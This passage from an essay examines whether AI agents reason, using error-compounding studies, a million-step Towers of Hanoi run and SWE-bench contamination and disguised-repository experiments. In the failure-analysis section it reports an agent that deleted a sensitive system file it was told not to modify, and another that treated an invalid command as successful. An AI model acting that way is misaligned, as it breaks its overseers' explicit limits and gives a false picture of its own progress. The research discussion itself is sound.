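A falling hazard rate seems to show that agents recover from their errors. An agent that has worked on a task for an hour without failing may have become familiar with the code and fixed its early mistakes, which would make it less likely to fail in the second hour. If so, Ord's earlier suggestion that agents recover poorly was too pessimistic, and the lower k for people would mean that they recover even better than agents do.

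However, the curves are fitted only to whether each run succeeded and how long the task takes a human, not to when a run went wrong. The hazard "in the second hour" comes from comparing one-hour tasks with different tasks that take two hours. Ord had pointed out in a footnote to the half-life paper that mixing easy and hard tasks can make the hazard appear to fall even if it is constant within each task.

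This effect can be strong. Suppose an agent never recovers from an error, and half the tasks in the suite are easy and half are hard. It has an 80% chance of completing an hour's work on an easy task and a 20% chance on a hard one, so its average at one hour is 50%. At four hours its chance is 0.8^4, or 41%, on easy tasks and 0.2^4, or 0.2%, on hard ones, for an average of about 21%. The Weibull curve for a typical agent gives 20%. If the chances at one hour are 90% and 10% instead, the average at four hours is 33%, close to the human figure of 31%. The hazard appears to fall because nearly all the long tasks the agent still completes are easy ones.

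METR's data does contain this mixture. Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's repeated runs on a task usually all succeed or all fail, so success depends largely on the task. The explanation also fits Ord's observation that k changed little as models improved, while the overall hazard rate fell. If each new model cut the hazard by the same factor on easy and hard tasks, the curve would stretch toward longer tasks and keep its shape. k could be lower for people for a similar reason, because METR pooled people of different skill.

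None of this shows that agents fail to recover. Kwa and colleagues examined failed runs and found that o1 repeated useless actions far less often than GPT-4 had, which is better evidence of improvement than any value of k. Estimates of k for single models are also noisy. Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a more human k, because its 50% horizon was long and its 80% horizon was only average, but he was puzzled to find that its estimated k was similar to those of other agents. Measuring how length affects a model requires lengthening a task while keeping its steps equally hard.

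### Adding numbers for a hundred turns

Sinha and colleagues designed a task with that property. They gave the model a dictionary that paired common five-letter English words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn they supplied a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The supplied words served as the plan and the dictionary as the knowledge, so the model only had to carry out the steps.

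All the open models in the first experiment except the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But when the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had to answer without writing out any working, it had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, even though nearly all of them could do a single step easily.

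The models' accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on, contrary to the assumption of a constant p. The cause could have been the growing amount of text or the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that previous total was wrong.

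With an error-free record, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text did some harm. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect under the same condition, but even they became less accurate as the share of errors in the record rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. In their explanation, training to predict the most likely next token also makes a model likely to continue a record full of errors with more errors.

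The pattern-matching thesis predicts this behavior well. The correct update on turn 100 depends only on the last total and one new number, so the proportion of mistakes in the preceding 99 turns should make no difference to a system that does the addition.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking switched on. These models write out working before they answer, and their developers trained them with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The training may have weakened their tendency to continue whatever text comes before. The setup also removed the working from previous turns, so the models may have approached each turn afresh. The second explanation has some support, because a model without thinking also improved when Sinha and colleagues showed it only the most recent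 turns.

Telling the models to check earlier totals was less effective. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checking used up their context windows and their accuracy collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. To repair its mistakes, an agent therefore needs a check that is more reliable than the original work. A compiler usually meets that requirement, but redoing the same sum may not.

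In a further experiment, Sinha and colleagues put many words into a single turn and measured the longest list a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written working, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two very large models, could add no more than six. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 steps, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. Addition is an easy case because a network could in principle add many numbers in parallel. The researchers therefore repeated the test with multiplying chains of 2 × 2 matrices, which is harder to do in parallel. Models without written working failed on just two matrices, and thinking again improved the results greatly.

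The dictionaries are random, so the model can't have stored the answers, and these results count against the recall version of the thesis. When a model correctly sums 2,000 numbers, it derives partial totals from the specific problem and uses them in later steps, as the working definition of reasoning requires. But the prompt explains the procedure and gives worked examples, so a model that only applies templates could do the same if it applied this one very reliably.

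The experiment also weakens a skeptical argument. *The Illusion of Thinking* inferred a limit on models' reasoning from their collapse on longer puzzles. Sinha and colleagues found a similar collapse in models that had the plan and could perform every step. They note that the models in the earlier study also followed the right plan for many moves before going wrong. Accumulated small errors are enough to explain such a collapse.

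### Where longer runs break down

Agents doing practical work have to make their own plans, and their long runs fail in more ways. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks in web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robotics by adding subtasks. They collected more than 3,100 runs by agents based on GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models. Success stayed stable or declined gradually at first, then dropped sharply. The sharp drop came after very few added subtasks in web browsing, and later in operating-system and database tasks.

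If errors compounded at a constant rate, the success rate would follow p^H, which falls fastest at the beginning and then levels off. Instead, it declined gently and then dropped sharply, so each added subtask lowered it more than the one before. This may be partly due to how Wang and colleagues lengthened the tasks. The agent had to fit the new subtasks together with the old ones, so a longer task required more planning as well as more steps.

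Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify the failures, after checking it against one person's labels on 40 failed runs. Bad plans for subtasks, lost information and forgotten instructions made up a substantial share of the failures. One agent was told not to modify sensitive system files but later wrote and ran a script that deleted one, although the instruction was still in its context. Another agent issued an invalid command, treated it as successful and kept building on it.

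Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in other researchers' annotated records of failed runs. They judged that agents compounded their own earlier mistakes in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistance, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on the household-task benchmark ALFWorld. They sorted these cases by hand and caution that whether a step in such a run was correct is often a matter of judgment.

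The planning failures are the better evidence for skeptics. Any reasoner could slip in a long sum, but Kambhampati argues that models cannot choose a workable order of subtasks unaided. Still, the same agents completed shorter tasks that also required some planning. Their failures show a limit on how much planning these models could manage in 2025. Such a sharp limit is compatible with both sides' accounts of what the models were doing on tasks within it.

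In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) reported on 23,392 runs by ten open models. Average success fell from 76% on tasks that take people up to five minutes to 52% on tasks that take two hours or more. The researchers argue that some models declined faster than independent errors would explain, because an agent tends to persist in a mistake once it has made one. Qwen3 30B, for example, succeeded on 75.8% of the short tasks. They counted a task of 30 to 120 minutes as four short tasks, so with independent errors the model would have succeeded on 0.758^4, or 33%, of these longer tasks, but it succeeded on 22%.

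The conclusion depends on treating the longer tasks as four times as long as the short ones. Measured by human time, they are at least six times as long, so the predicted success rate is at most 0.758^6, or 19%, which is below the actual rate. The discrepancy is much larger for stronger models. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 93% of the short tasks and 80% of those that take two hours or more. Those longer tasks are at least 24 times as long as the short ones, so a constant hazard per human minute would predict a success rate of at most 17%.

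The type of work explains much of this. Khanal and colleagues also scored tasks with partial credit for finished subtasks, and the average score on programming tasks fell from 0.90 in the shortest group to 0.44 in the longest, while the average on document-processing tasks fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight actions from an agent. Human time is then a poor measure of how many steps the agent takes, and a suite that pools such tasks with programming tasks contains the kind of mixture that makes a hazard rate appear to fall.

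The experiments that lengthened one kind of task at a time support the same explanation. Wang and colleagues found that extra subtasks hurt performance by increasing amounts, and Sinha and colleagues found that models without thinking became less accurate with each turn. Only the pooled METR data suggest that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. The comparison is loose because the studies used different agents and tasks, but it suggests that Hamilton's k largely reflects a mixture of tasks.

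### A million steps without an error

Ordinary engineering can make a run almost arbitrarily long if the steps are simple enough. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. The models tested on the same puzzle in *The Illusion of Thinking* succeeded reliably only up to five or six disks, or at most 63 moves.

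Meyerson and colleagues called a language model separately for every move. Each prompt contained the rules, a complete strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, and an ordinary program passed both to the next call. No call included the history of the run, so a mistake could not affect later moves through the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found.

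The program also took a vote on every move. It kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the model gives the right answer with probability p, and all its wrong answers are the same, the right answer wins by a margin of k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Meyerson and colleagues measured an accuracy of roughly 99.9% for responses of ordinary length. If each response is correct with probability p = 0.999, requiring a three-vote margin reduces the chance of a wrong decision to about one in a billion, and all 1,048,575 moves are correct with probability 99.9%. Without voting, the chance of a perfect run would be about 1 in 10^456.

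Voting works only if separate answers rarely share the same mistake. In preliminary experiments, Meyerson and colleagues noticed that a model that was going wrong tended to write too much or break the required format, so they discarded responses with either fault. With voting and this filter, gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without a thinking mode, completed the whole puzzle without an error, though one move took 18 rounds of voting.

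Voting helped much less in Sinha and colleagues' addition task, where it improved one Gemma3 model only marginally. A likely reason is that all the votes in that task were based on the same growing record, including its mistakes, while each of Meyerson and colleagues' calls started from a short, correct prompt.

Meyerson and colleagues say their experiment tested execution, not insight, and they leave open whether the model reasons. The prompt supplied the strategy, the researchers decided what counted as a step, and the program stored the position and counted the votes. The model applied a stated rule to one position at a time. Both a reasoner and a system that only fills in templates could do that, so the million-step success is little evidence either way. The method also requires someone to find suitable steps, and the researchers say it is unknown which important problems can be divided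 this way.

### What length alone can show

METR's agents receive neither a strategy nor a ready-made division into steps, so their long runs demand more of the model, but the time horizon doesn't measure how much more. Ord's original formula roughly converts the first GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes into an 82% chance of getting through each minute of human work, and Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours into a 99.9% chance. The entire increase could in principle have come from greater reliability on familiar steps. It could also have come from repairing mistakes better, planning better, or succeeding on kinds of step that earlier models always failed.

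Agents of this kind complete long, useful tasks while writing one token at a time, which refutes LeCun's argument as a forecast for them. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens during a task and succeeds half the time. If every error were fatal, the chance of an error would have to be about seven in a million per token. Either errors are that rare or, more plausibly, most of them are harmless or the agent repairs them.

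That result removes a reason for thinking that long tasks were impossible, and so removes one objection to machine reasoning. It is not positive evidence of reasoning, because a system using reliable templates and a good verifier would also keep working for hours. The evidence has to come from particular steps that nobody supplied and that the model could not have remembered. If an agent inferred the cause of an unfamiliar bug and used that inference in its repair, this single step would be stronger evidence against the pattern-matching thesis than a million moves of a puzzle whose solution is in the prompt.

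## Remembered fixes in SWE-bench Verified

Repairing a bug in a large program seems to require a step of that kind. The bug report describes a symptom, and the agent has to work out the cause from the code. SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, made such repairs the standard test of coding agents. But its bugs come from public projects whose maintainers fixed them long ago, so the fixes may be in the models' training data, a problem researchers call contamination. If agents pass by remembering the fixes, their scores are what the recall version of the thesis predicts.

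### How a SWE-bench problem works

SWE-bench contains 2,294 problems from twelve open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Each problem begins with an issue, usually a bug report, that the project's maintainers resolved by accepting a code change. The benchmark includes only changes that also altered the project's tests. According to Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, the agent receives the issue's title and text and the repository as it stood before the fix. It doesn't receive the maintainers' fix, known as the gold patch, or the tests that came with it.

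When the agent submits its own change, a program runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second group passed before the change and should still pass, to check that the agent hasn't broken anything else. The problem counts as solved only if every test passes.

Some of the original problems were vague, and some had tests that rejected correct fixes. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), software engineers reviewed 1,699 of them, three to a problem, and kept 500. OpenAI released these in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. Most are small. The reviewers estimated that an engineer who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. In the under-15-minute group, the gold patch changes five lines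 on average. Nearly half of the 500 come from one project, the web framework Django.

Solving one of these problems looked like evidence of reasoning because a guess is very unlikely to work. The repositories contain more than 700 Python files on average, the faulty lines may be far from where the symptom appears, and the agent can't adjust its fix to tests it never sees. An agent with no memory of the project would have to work out from the issue and the code where the fault is and how to fix it.

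Scores rose quickly. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best result on the full benchmark went from 0.17% to about 22% in less than a year. On Verified, the SWE-agent scaffold with GPT-4 solved 22.4%. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) lists 133 entries on the Verified leaderboard by September 2025, with a median score of 46.6% and a best of 76.8%. The record was 80.9% in February 2026, and Anthropic later reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. These scores are only roughly comparable, because some developers left out problems that wouldn't run on their machines. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 problems, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

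### What models know before they see the code

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models a project's name and the text of an issue, without any code, and asked which file needed to change. They repeated the test on newer issues from the same projects and on issues from seven other popular Python projects, such as NumPy and pandas.

| Source of the issues | All ten models | o3 | o3, when the issue gives no file path or import |
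|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60–76% | 76% | 70% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 43–59% | 59% | 50% |
| Seven other projects | 46–56% | 55% | 47% |

The paper's abstract gives 53% as the highest accuracy on the other projects, but its chart shows 56% for Claude 4 Opus and 55% for o3.

Models name the right file about half the time in projects outside the benchmark, which shows that the task is often possible without memorizing the benchmark. Issues contain many clues. In one Verified problem, a user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, complains about an option of a class called RidgeClassifierCV, and the sample code in the report imports linear_model, the folder that contains the class. An experienced scikit-learn developer could probably name the file without looking it up.

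That kind of expertise doesn't explain why o3's accuracy was 17 percentage points lower on newer issues from the same projects than on the benchmark's issues, since a Django expert should be able to locate a new bug about as well as an old one. The review that produced Verified removed vague issues, which could account for some of the difference. But the models also scored 57–71% on 200 older problems that are not in Verified, well above their scores on newer issues. Some of the newer issues may involve code that the maintainers wrote or moved after the models were trained. Apart from that, the most likely explanation is that the models remember something about the particular issues or their fixes.

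In another experiment, Liang and colleagues removed from a file every function that the gold patch had changed. They gave a model the issue, the rest of the file and the names of the missing functions, and asked it to write those functions. They measured the share of five-token sequences in its answer that also occurred in the real code. For Claude 4 Opus, the overlap was 34.9% on Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on the other popular projects. In the paper's text, the 18.2% is for problems from outside the benchmark's projects, but in its chart, it is for the newer issues from the benchmark's projects.

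This experiment mostly measures memory of the projects, not of the fixes. A gold patch usually changes only a few lines of a function. Liang and colleagues also compared the models' answers with the function before the fix, and Claude 4 Opus matched the fixed version only about six points better than the faulty one. Even perfect memory of a small fix would produce only a small difference, so the comparison can't rule such memory out. But in a normal run the agent receives the old code anyway, so remembering that code reveals little of the solution.

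The third experiment tested more directly whether models remember the fixes. Liang and colleagues showed a model only the lines just before each change in the gold patch, without the issue text, and asked it to continue. They counted a problem as compromised if the model reproduced at least one changed passage exactly. The compromised share of Verified ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus. A changed passage can be a single predictable line, and a gold patch may have several passages, so an exact match doesn't always mean that the model knows the whole fix. Liang and colleagues also didn't run this test on newer issues, which would have shown how often models match by chance.

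### OpenAI's audit

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and urged other developers to do the same. It had selected 138 problems that o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers had reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. Brand and Denain had earlier inspected 40 of the hardest problems and put the error rate at 5–10%.

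The most common flaw was a test that accepts only one way of writing the fix. In a problem from pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests import a function called get_annotation. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Other tests check behavior that the issue doesn't describe. In a problem from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, the tests cover three defects, but the issue describes only one of them.

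An agent's failure on such a problem is therefore no evidence that it cannot reason, since a perfect reasoner would probably fail too. For the same reason, success raises the suspicion that the agent remembered the fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one from Django, the tests require a new parameter called edit_only, which isn't explicitly requested in the issue. While solving it, GPT-5.2 wrote that this parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django did add it in version 4.1, and OpenAI concludes that the model knew this from the release notes. The model remembered a detail that the solution needed, but it still had to write the code that made the parameter work.

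The flaws also change what the highest scores mean. If 82 problems are close to impossible without inside knowledge, the remaining problems, about 418, make up 84% of the benchmark. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, or about 470 problems, so it must have solved at least 50 of the flawed ones. A model might guess some function names from a project's naming habits, and a thorough repair might happen to fix defects the issue doesn't mention. Still, the part of a score above 84% is better evidence of memory or good guesses than of reasoning.

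OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about every problem, for up to 15 turns each, to find out what they remembered. GPT-5 was given the gold patch, and another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. OpenAI doesn't report how many problems each model remembered, but it published one striking transcript from each. The transcripts show quite different amounts of knowledge.

Given only the identifier of a Django problem about usernames, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the gold patch, including the two changed lines and their line numbers. The model retrieved a stored solution, as the recall version describes.

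Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library. The gold patch deletes those lines, so they are in the repository that every agent receives, and the question already included the fact that the fix stopped an automatic conversion. The transcript shows that the model remembered the old code in detail and which lines the fix concerned, but neither would save an agent much work once it had opened the file.

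OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's answer to a third problem as the exact gold patch, but the model put the new lines in the wrong place. Django's login code should stop early if it has no username or no password, but it must first check whether the username arrived under another field name, such as "email". The maintainers added the early stop after that check, while GPT-5.2 put it before. With GPT-5.2's version, a program that passes the username as "email" could no longer log anyone in. An agent that started from this memory would still have to notice the error by reading the code or running the existing tests.

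### Fixes in the issue text

An agent doesn't need to remember a fix if the issue contains it. Aleithan and colleagues examined 251 changes by SWE-agent with GPT-4 that had passed all the tests. For 32.67% of them, the issue or the comments below it contained the solution. On Verified, this was true of 37 of 112 changes (33%). Since an agent normally receives the issue but not the later comments, these figures probably overstate how often the agent was given the solution.

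Brand and Denain reject the term "leak" for such cases because users often suggest a fix when they report a bug, and many projects ask them to. This is a good defense of the benchmark as a picture of real work, but it doesn't make the successes better evidence of reasoning. If the issue contains the new line of code, solving the problem mostly shows that the agent could find where to put it.

Aleithan and colleagues also judged 25 of the 112 changes on Verified to be wrong or incomplete, even though they passed the tests. That leaves 50 correct repairs for which the agent had to find the solution itself or remember it.

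### Whether the memory produced the repair

A model that can recite a fix may still have worked the problem out. Liang and colleagues' experiments and most of OpenAI's audit measured what models could produce when prompted, not what they used while working as agents. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen in training, but gives no figures.

Exposure to the fixes isn't enough for a model to solve the issues. More than 94% of the issues in the full benchmark predate the training data cutoffs of the models that Aleithan and colleagues studied, yet GPT-4 with SWE-agent solved only about one in eight. Later models may have seen the fixes more often or remembered more of them. In the continuation experiment, exact matches rose from 12.1% of problems for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus, so better memory could have contributed to the rise in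 scores.

Remembered fixes are unlikely to account for all of the models' success. Claude 4 Opus solved over 70% of Verified with tools. Even if it solved every problem in the 31.6% for which it had reproduced part of the fix from memory alone, it would still have solved more than half of the rest. But a single test can miss some memories, and more persistent questioning does find more. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) revealed each issue bit by bit and found that every model they tested recalled something specific about more than 65% of the problems. In most of those cases, the models recalled less than the fix. They recalled actual lines of the patch or details of the tests for more than 18% of the problems.

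A more direct approach is to examine the solutions. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared agents' work on its own benchmark with the reference solutions and found that the tests the agents wrote shared only about 10% of their added lines with the originals. Low overlap is good evidence against copying, but high overlap is harder to interpret on Verified, because many bugs there have one natural repair of a few lines, which a copyist and a careful programmer would both write. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes having a model solve a problem many times in separate sessions and treating identical answers as a sign of memory, but the same difficulty applies.

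Anthropic used a filter of this kind when it compared Claude Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6. It scored solutions for signs of memorization and removed any problem where either model's solution scored too high. At the standard threshold of 0.7, Mythos Preview's lead shrank by no more than 3.5 points. Its full lead on Verified was 13 points, so most of that lead remained after filtering.

The result depends on how well the filter detects remembered fixes. In *anthropic-error*, the programmer kmdupr33 simulated a newer model whose additional successes all have raised memorization scores. With the simulation's settings, about a third of those successes would still score below 0.7 and pass the filter. Recall could therefore produce part of a lead that remains after filtering, though the filter would have to miss remembered fixes often for recall to produce ten points.

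### Which successes still count

Passing a problem's tests is no evidence of reasoning if the tests require something that neither the issue nor the code reveals. Even a model that reasons well would fail such tests unless it remembered the fix, and a model that remembered it might pass without reasoning. The Django problem with edit_only has such tests, as do most of the flawed problems in OpenAI's audit.

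Problems for which the model can recite the whole fix provide evidence that is nearly as weak. The model is then likely to succeed whether or not it reasons, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The ratio might rise a little if the remembered fix is faulty, as with the misplaced login check, and the record of the run shows the agent finding and correcting the fault. A fix given in the issue text has much the same effect as a remembered one.

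If the model remembers only which file to change, it doesn't have to work out where the file is, but it still has to work out the repair. People benefit from the same kind of knowledge. The maintainers METR timed were much faster in their own repository than outside contractors, but that doesn't suggest they weren't reasoning. A Django expert knows where Django keeps its login code and still has to work out why a particular login fails.

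The strongest successes on Verified are those where the test is sound, the issue doesn't contain the fix, and the model shows no sign of remembering the repair. They count against the recall version of the thesis, but only weakly against the template version. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes having seen a test question from having seen thousands of similar ones. It argues that the second kind of exposure can let a model solve a problem by completing a familiar pattern, where it once needed several steps of reasoning. A model trained on years of Django's history has seen many five-line Django repairs, and may need little more than a practiced routine to write a new one.

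Nobody can yet sort the 500 problems into these groups with confidence, because a model that fails to recite a fix may still remember it. Contamination therefore makes a high score on Verified weaker evidence against the recall version, but it doesn't make the score evidence for that version. To separate the two explanations, experimenters have to make any remembered fix useless, either by disguising the repository, as Chen and colleagues did, or by using bugs first reported after the model was trained.

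## Bug fixing in disguised repositories and on new issues

If agents pass SWE-bench Verified by recalling fixes that maintainers published years ago, their scores should collapse once the issue and the code no longer look like the originals. Chen and colleagues built a tool called SchrodingerRepo to check this, applying the idea behind Kambhampati's disguised Blocks World to real programs. It is the most direct test of the recall explanation so far.

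### Four changes that leave the bug in place

SchrodingerRepo starts with the text of the issue. A language model paraphrases it, reorders it and drops details that the task doesn't need. Another model checks that the new text still contains every requirement, and an engineer reviews the result.

The tool also renames the project's own folders, files, classes and functions. It splits each name into words and replaces each word with the same substitute everywhere. Django's QuerySet, for example, might become LedgerSuite, and other names that contain "Query" would then contain "Ledger". Python's built-in names and those of outside libraries stay the same. The files on disk keep their original names, and a translation program converts everything the agent reads into the new names and converts the agent's commands back before the computer runs them.

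The tool shuffles the functions, classes and methods within a file, but keeps any order that Python needs to load the file. An AI agent then rewrites the code around the bug so that it looks different but behaves the same, including the bug. To limit the cost, Chen and colleagues reordered code only in the files that the gold patch changes and rewrote only the passages related to that patch.

After reordering or rewriting, they ran the benchmark's tests and kept the new version only if the previously passing tests still passed and the bug remained. Human reviewers also inspected 100 random examples of each kind of change and confirmed that the task was the same and the agent had equivalent information. When an agent finished, the tool translated the repair back to the original names so that the usual tests could score it.

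Chen and colleagues made three disguised versions of each problem and averaged the results. Every model ran in the bare mini-swe-agent scaffold, with a limit of 250 actions per problem.

### Most successes survive the disguise

| Model | Solved, original | Solved, disguised | Share of successes lost | Average actions, original and disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 8% | 46 and 100 |
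| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 19% | 20 and 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 24% | 11 and 20 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 25% | 51 and 92 |

Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite attempted only the 300 problems for which Chen and colleagues had found the strongest signs of leakage, while the other models attempted all 500. The share lost is the drop in score divided by the original score, so for GPT-5.4-mini it is 11.2 / 46.8, or 24%. The share lost is a net figure, since an agent may also solve a few problems only in their disguised form.

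The models lost about 8% to 25% of their successes. All four drops were statistically significant, so familiarity with the original repositories had probably raised the scores. But if the models had only been recalling fixes, their success rates should have collapsed, and at least three quarters of the successes remained. To produce these by recall, a model would have to recognize a reworded issue and then adapt the remembered fix to renamed and rearranged code.

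Django still works the same way when every class is renamed, so a model might recognize it and remember the idea of a fix without its exact text. Chen and colleagues don't report repeating their recall test on the disguised issues, so it is unclear how often the models recognized the original repositories.

They tested each change separately on three of the models. Rewording the issue did not change the two GPT models' scores but lowered DeepSeek-v4-Flash's by 2 points. Renaming lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, reordering by 0.8 to 3.4, and rewriting the code near the bug by 1.2 to 2.8.

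If the models had mainly copied remembered lines, rewriting the surrounding code should have reduced their success more, because the old lines would often no longer have fitted. Names are most useful for locating the fault. The results therefore suggest that the models' familiarity with the code helped them more with finding the fault than with repairing it. This is consistent with the earlier recall experiments, in which models could often name the right file but less often reproduce the fix.

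### A Django bug under two sets of names

One of the disguised problems shows how losing familiar names affects a run. Django automatically gives certain classes a method called get_FOO_display, where FOO is the name of a field. A user had written a method with that name, and Django replaced it with the generated one.

In the original repository, the agent listed the files and searched the folder django/db/models for names of this form. The search led directly to the code that attaches the generated method to the class, and the agent saw that this code never checked whether the class already had such a method. The agent added the check, which fixed the bug. The run took 37 actions.

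In the disguised repository, the generated methods had names like render_FOO_label, and the relevant file was in storage_engine/object_models/entries. The agent first listed the Python files and read through the folder tree, then searched the source code and tests for methods related to display. Even after finding the code that generated the methods, it read the surrounding code, tests and configuration files, and set up a small reproduction to confirm that this was the behavior the issue described. It took 217 actions and submitted the same patch.

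An existence check is the natural fix for this bug, so the agent could have written the identical patch with or without remembering the repair. The steps it took are more informative, because without the familiar path it had to work out from the code which method the issue was about and where the program created that method. Its repair depended on both results.

The same shift appears across the benchmark. Chen and colleagues broke down the extra actions of two models, and for each model more than 80% of those actions were moving around the repository, searching, reading, or running small pieces of code to see what they did. Few were edits or tests of the repair.

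DeepSeek-v4-Flash ran such small experiments much more often than GPT-5.4-mini did, and it lost a smaller share of its successes when the problems were disguised. An agent may therefore be able to make up for not recognizing a repository by investigating it, though a comparison of two models is weak evidence. The investigation also requires more processing. DeepSeek-v4-Flash processed about 3.7 million input tokens per disguised problem, compared with about 1.0 million per original one.

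The limit on actions may also have ended some of DeepSeek-v4-Flash's longer runs before it could finish. It averaged 100 actions in the disguised repositories, and the Django run came within 33 actions of the limit. GPT-5.4-mini averaged only 20, so the limit is unlikely to explain its larger drop in successes.

### Whether the new names made the problems harder

A lower score on a disguised repository doesn't prove that a model had been relying on memory, because a model that reasons well would also do worse after losing useful evidence about what the code is for. Any programmer can tell from the name "QuerySet" that the class has something to do with database queries, while "LedgerSuite" suggests accounting. Losing such clues hurts people too, as METR's small experiment with meaningless file names showed.

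Chen and colleagues tested whether the new names simply made code harder to understand, using 110 issues from March 2026. These issues appeared after the release of GPT-5.4-mini, so the model couldn't have memorized their fixes. If the new names made code harder to understand, the model should have done worse on these issues too. Instead, it solved 17.27% of them with the original names and the same share with the new ones. The new names raised its average number of actions by only 8%, compared with 76% on Verified.

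This result favors lost familiarity as the explanation, but the control is small. The model solved about 19 of the 110 issues. If the disguise had reduced its successes by 24%, as on Verified, it would have solved four or five fewer, and chance could hide a difference of that size. Chen and colleagues also ran the control on only one model.

The newer issues also come from different projects, so the control can't separate memory of particular fixes from general familiarity with Django. An experienced Django developer has that familiarity and would also work more slowly if the names were changed. Chen and colleagues found that, among the new issues, the extra work was greatest in old, widely used repositories. No model had seen those fixes, so general familiarity with the code is the more likely cause there.

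They also disguised three repositories and had models answer 144 questions about them. Answering the questions required no repair, so there was no fix to remember. GPT-5.4-mini's average score still fell from 70.4 to 65.7, mostly because of the renaming. DeepSeek-v4-Flash's score barely changed, from 73.0 to 72.4, but it needed 43% more actions. Some of the loss on Verified therefore probably has nothing to do with remembered fixes, and the 8% to 25% is a poor measure of how many repairs came from memory.

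The models in the experiment were also well below the best available. On September 1, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, both in mini-swe-agent. It is hard to predict how these models would do on disguised repositories, because they may be better at exploring strange code but may also remember more. Models that score this high must also have passed some of the problems in Verified that OpenAI's audit found to be flawed.

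### Bugs from after the model's release

New issues avoid the problem of an imperfect disguise, since a model can't remember a fix written after it was trained. For this reason, the benchmark *SWE-rebench*, the source of the 110 issues in the control, uses an automated pipeline to collect new tasks from GitHub. According to *SWE-rebench* (2025), the team runs every model five times with the same minimal scaffold and the same prompts.

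The SWE-rebench leaderboard for February 2026 contains 57 problems from 46 repositories. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3%, but it was released that same month, so the scores of older models are better evidence. A version of GPT-5.2 dated December 11, 2025 solved 64.4% of the February problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been on the leaderboard since October 2025, solved 60.0%. Neither of these older models can have memorized a fix unless it was circulating long before the date of its problem.

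These results are hard to reconcile with the recall version. A defender could reply that the models retrieved fixes for similar bugs and edited them. But the more a model has to change a fix from one project to make it work in another, the more this explanation resembles the template version instead of recall.

Each of the few problems is worth nearly two percentage points, so the order of the leading models means little. The successes were fairly consistent, however. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 34 problems in all five attempts and only six others in some attempts but not all.

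The record on Verified in February was 80.9%, well above the best score on the new issues. Memory could explain part of the difference, but the new issues may also be harder, and the developers of the models used different scaffolds.

A model can't have memorized the fix for a new issue, but it could still look it up online, because the fix is already public when researchers run the test. SWE-rebench therefore turned off web search for the commercial agents Claude Code and Codex. In some tasks, it also gives the agent the names and descriptions of the functions that the tests call, to avoid Verified's problem with unstated function names.

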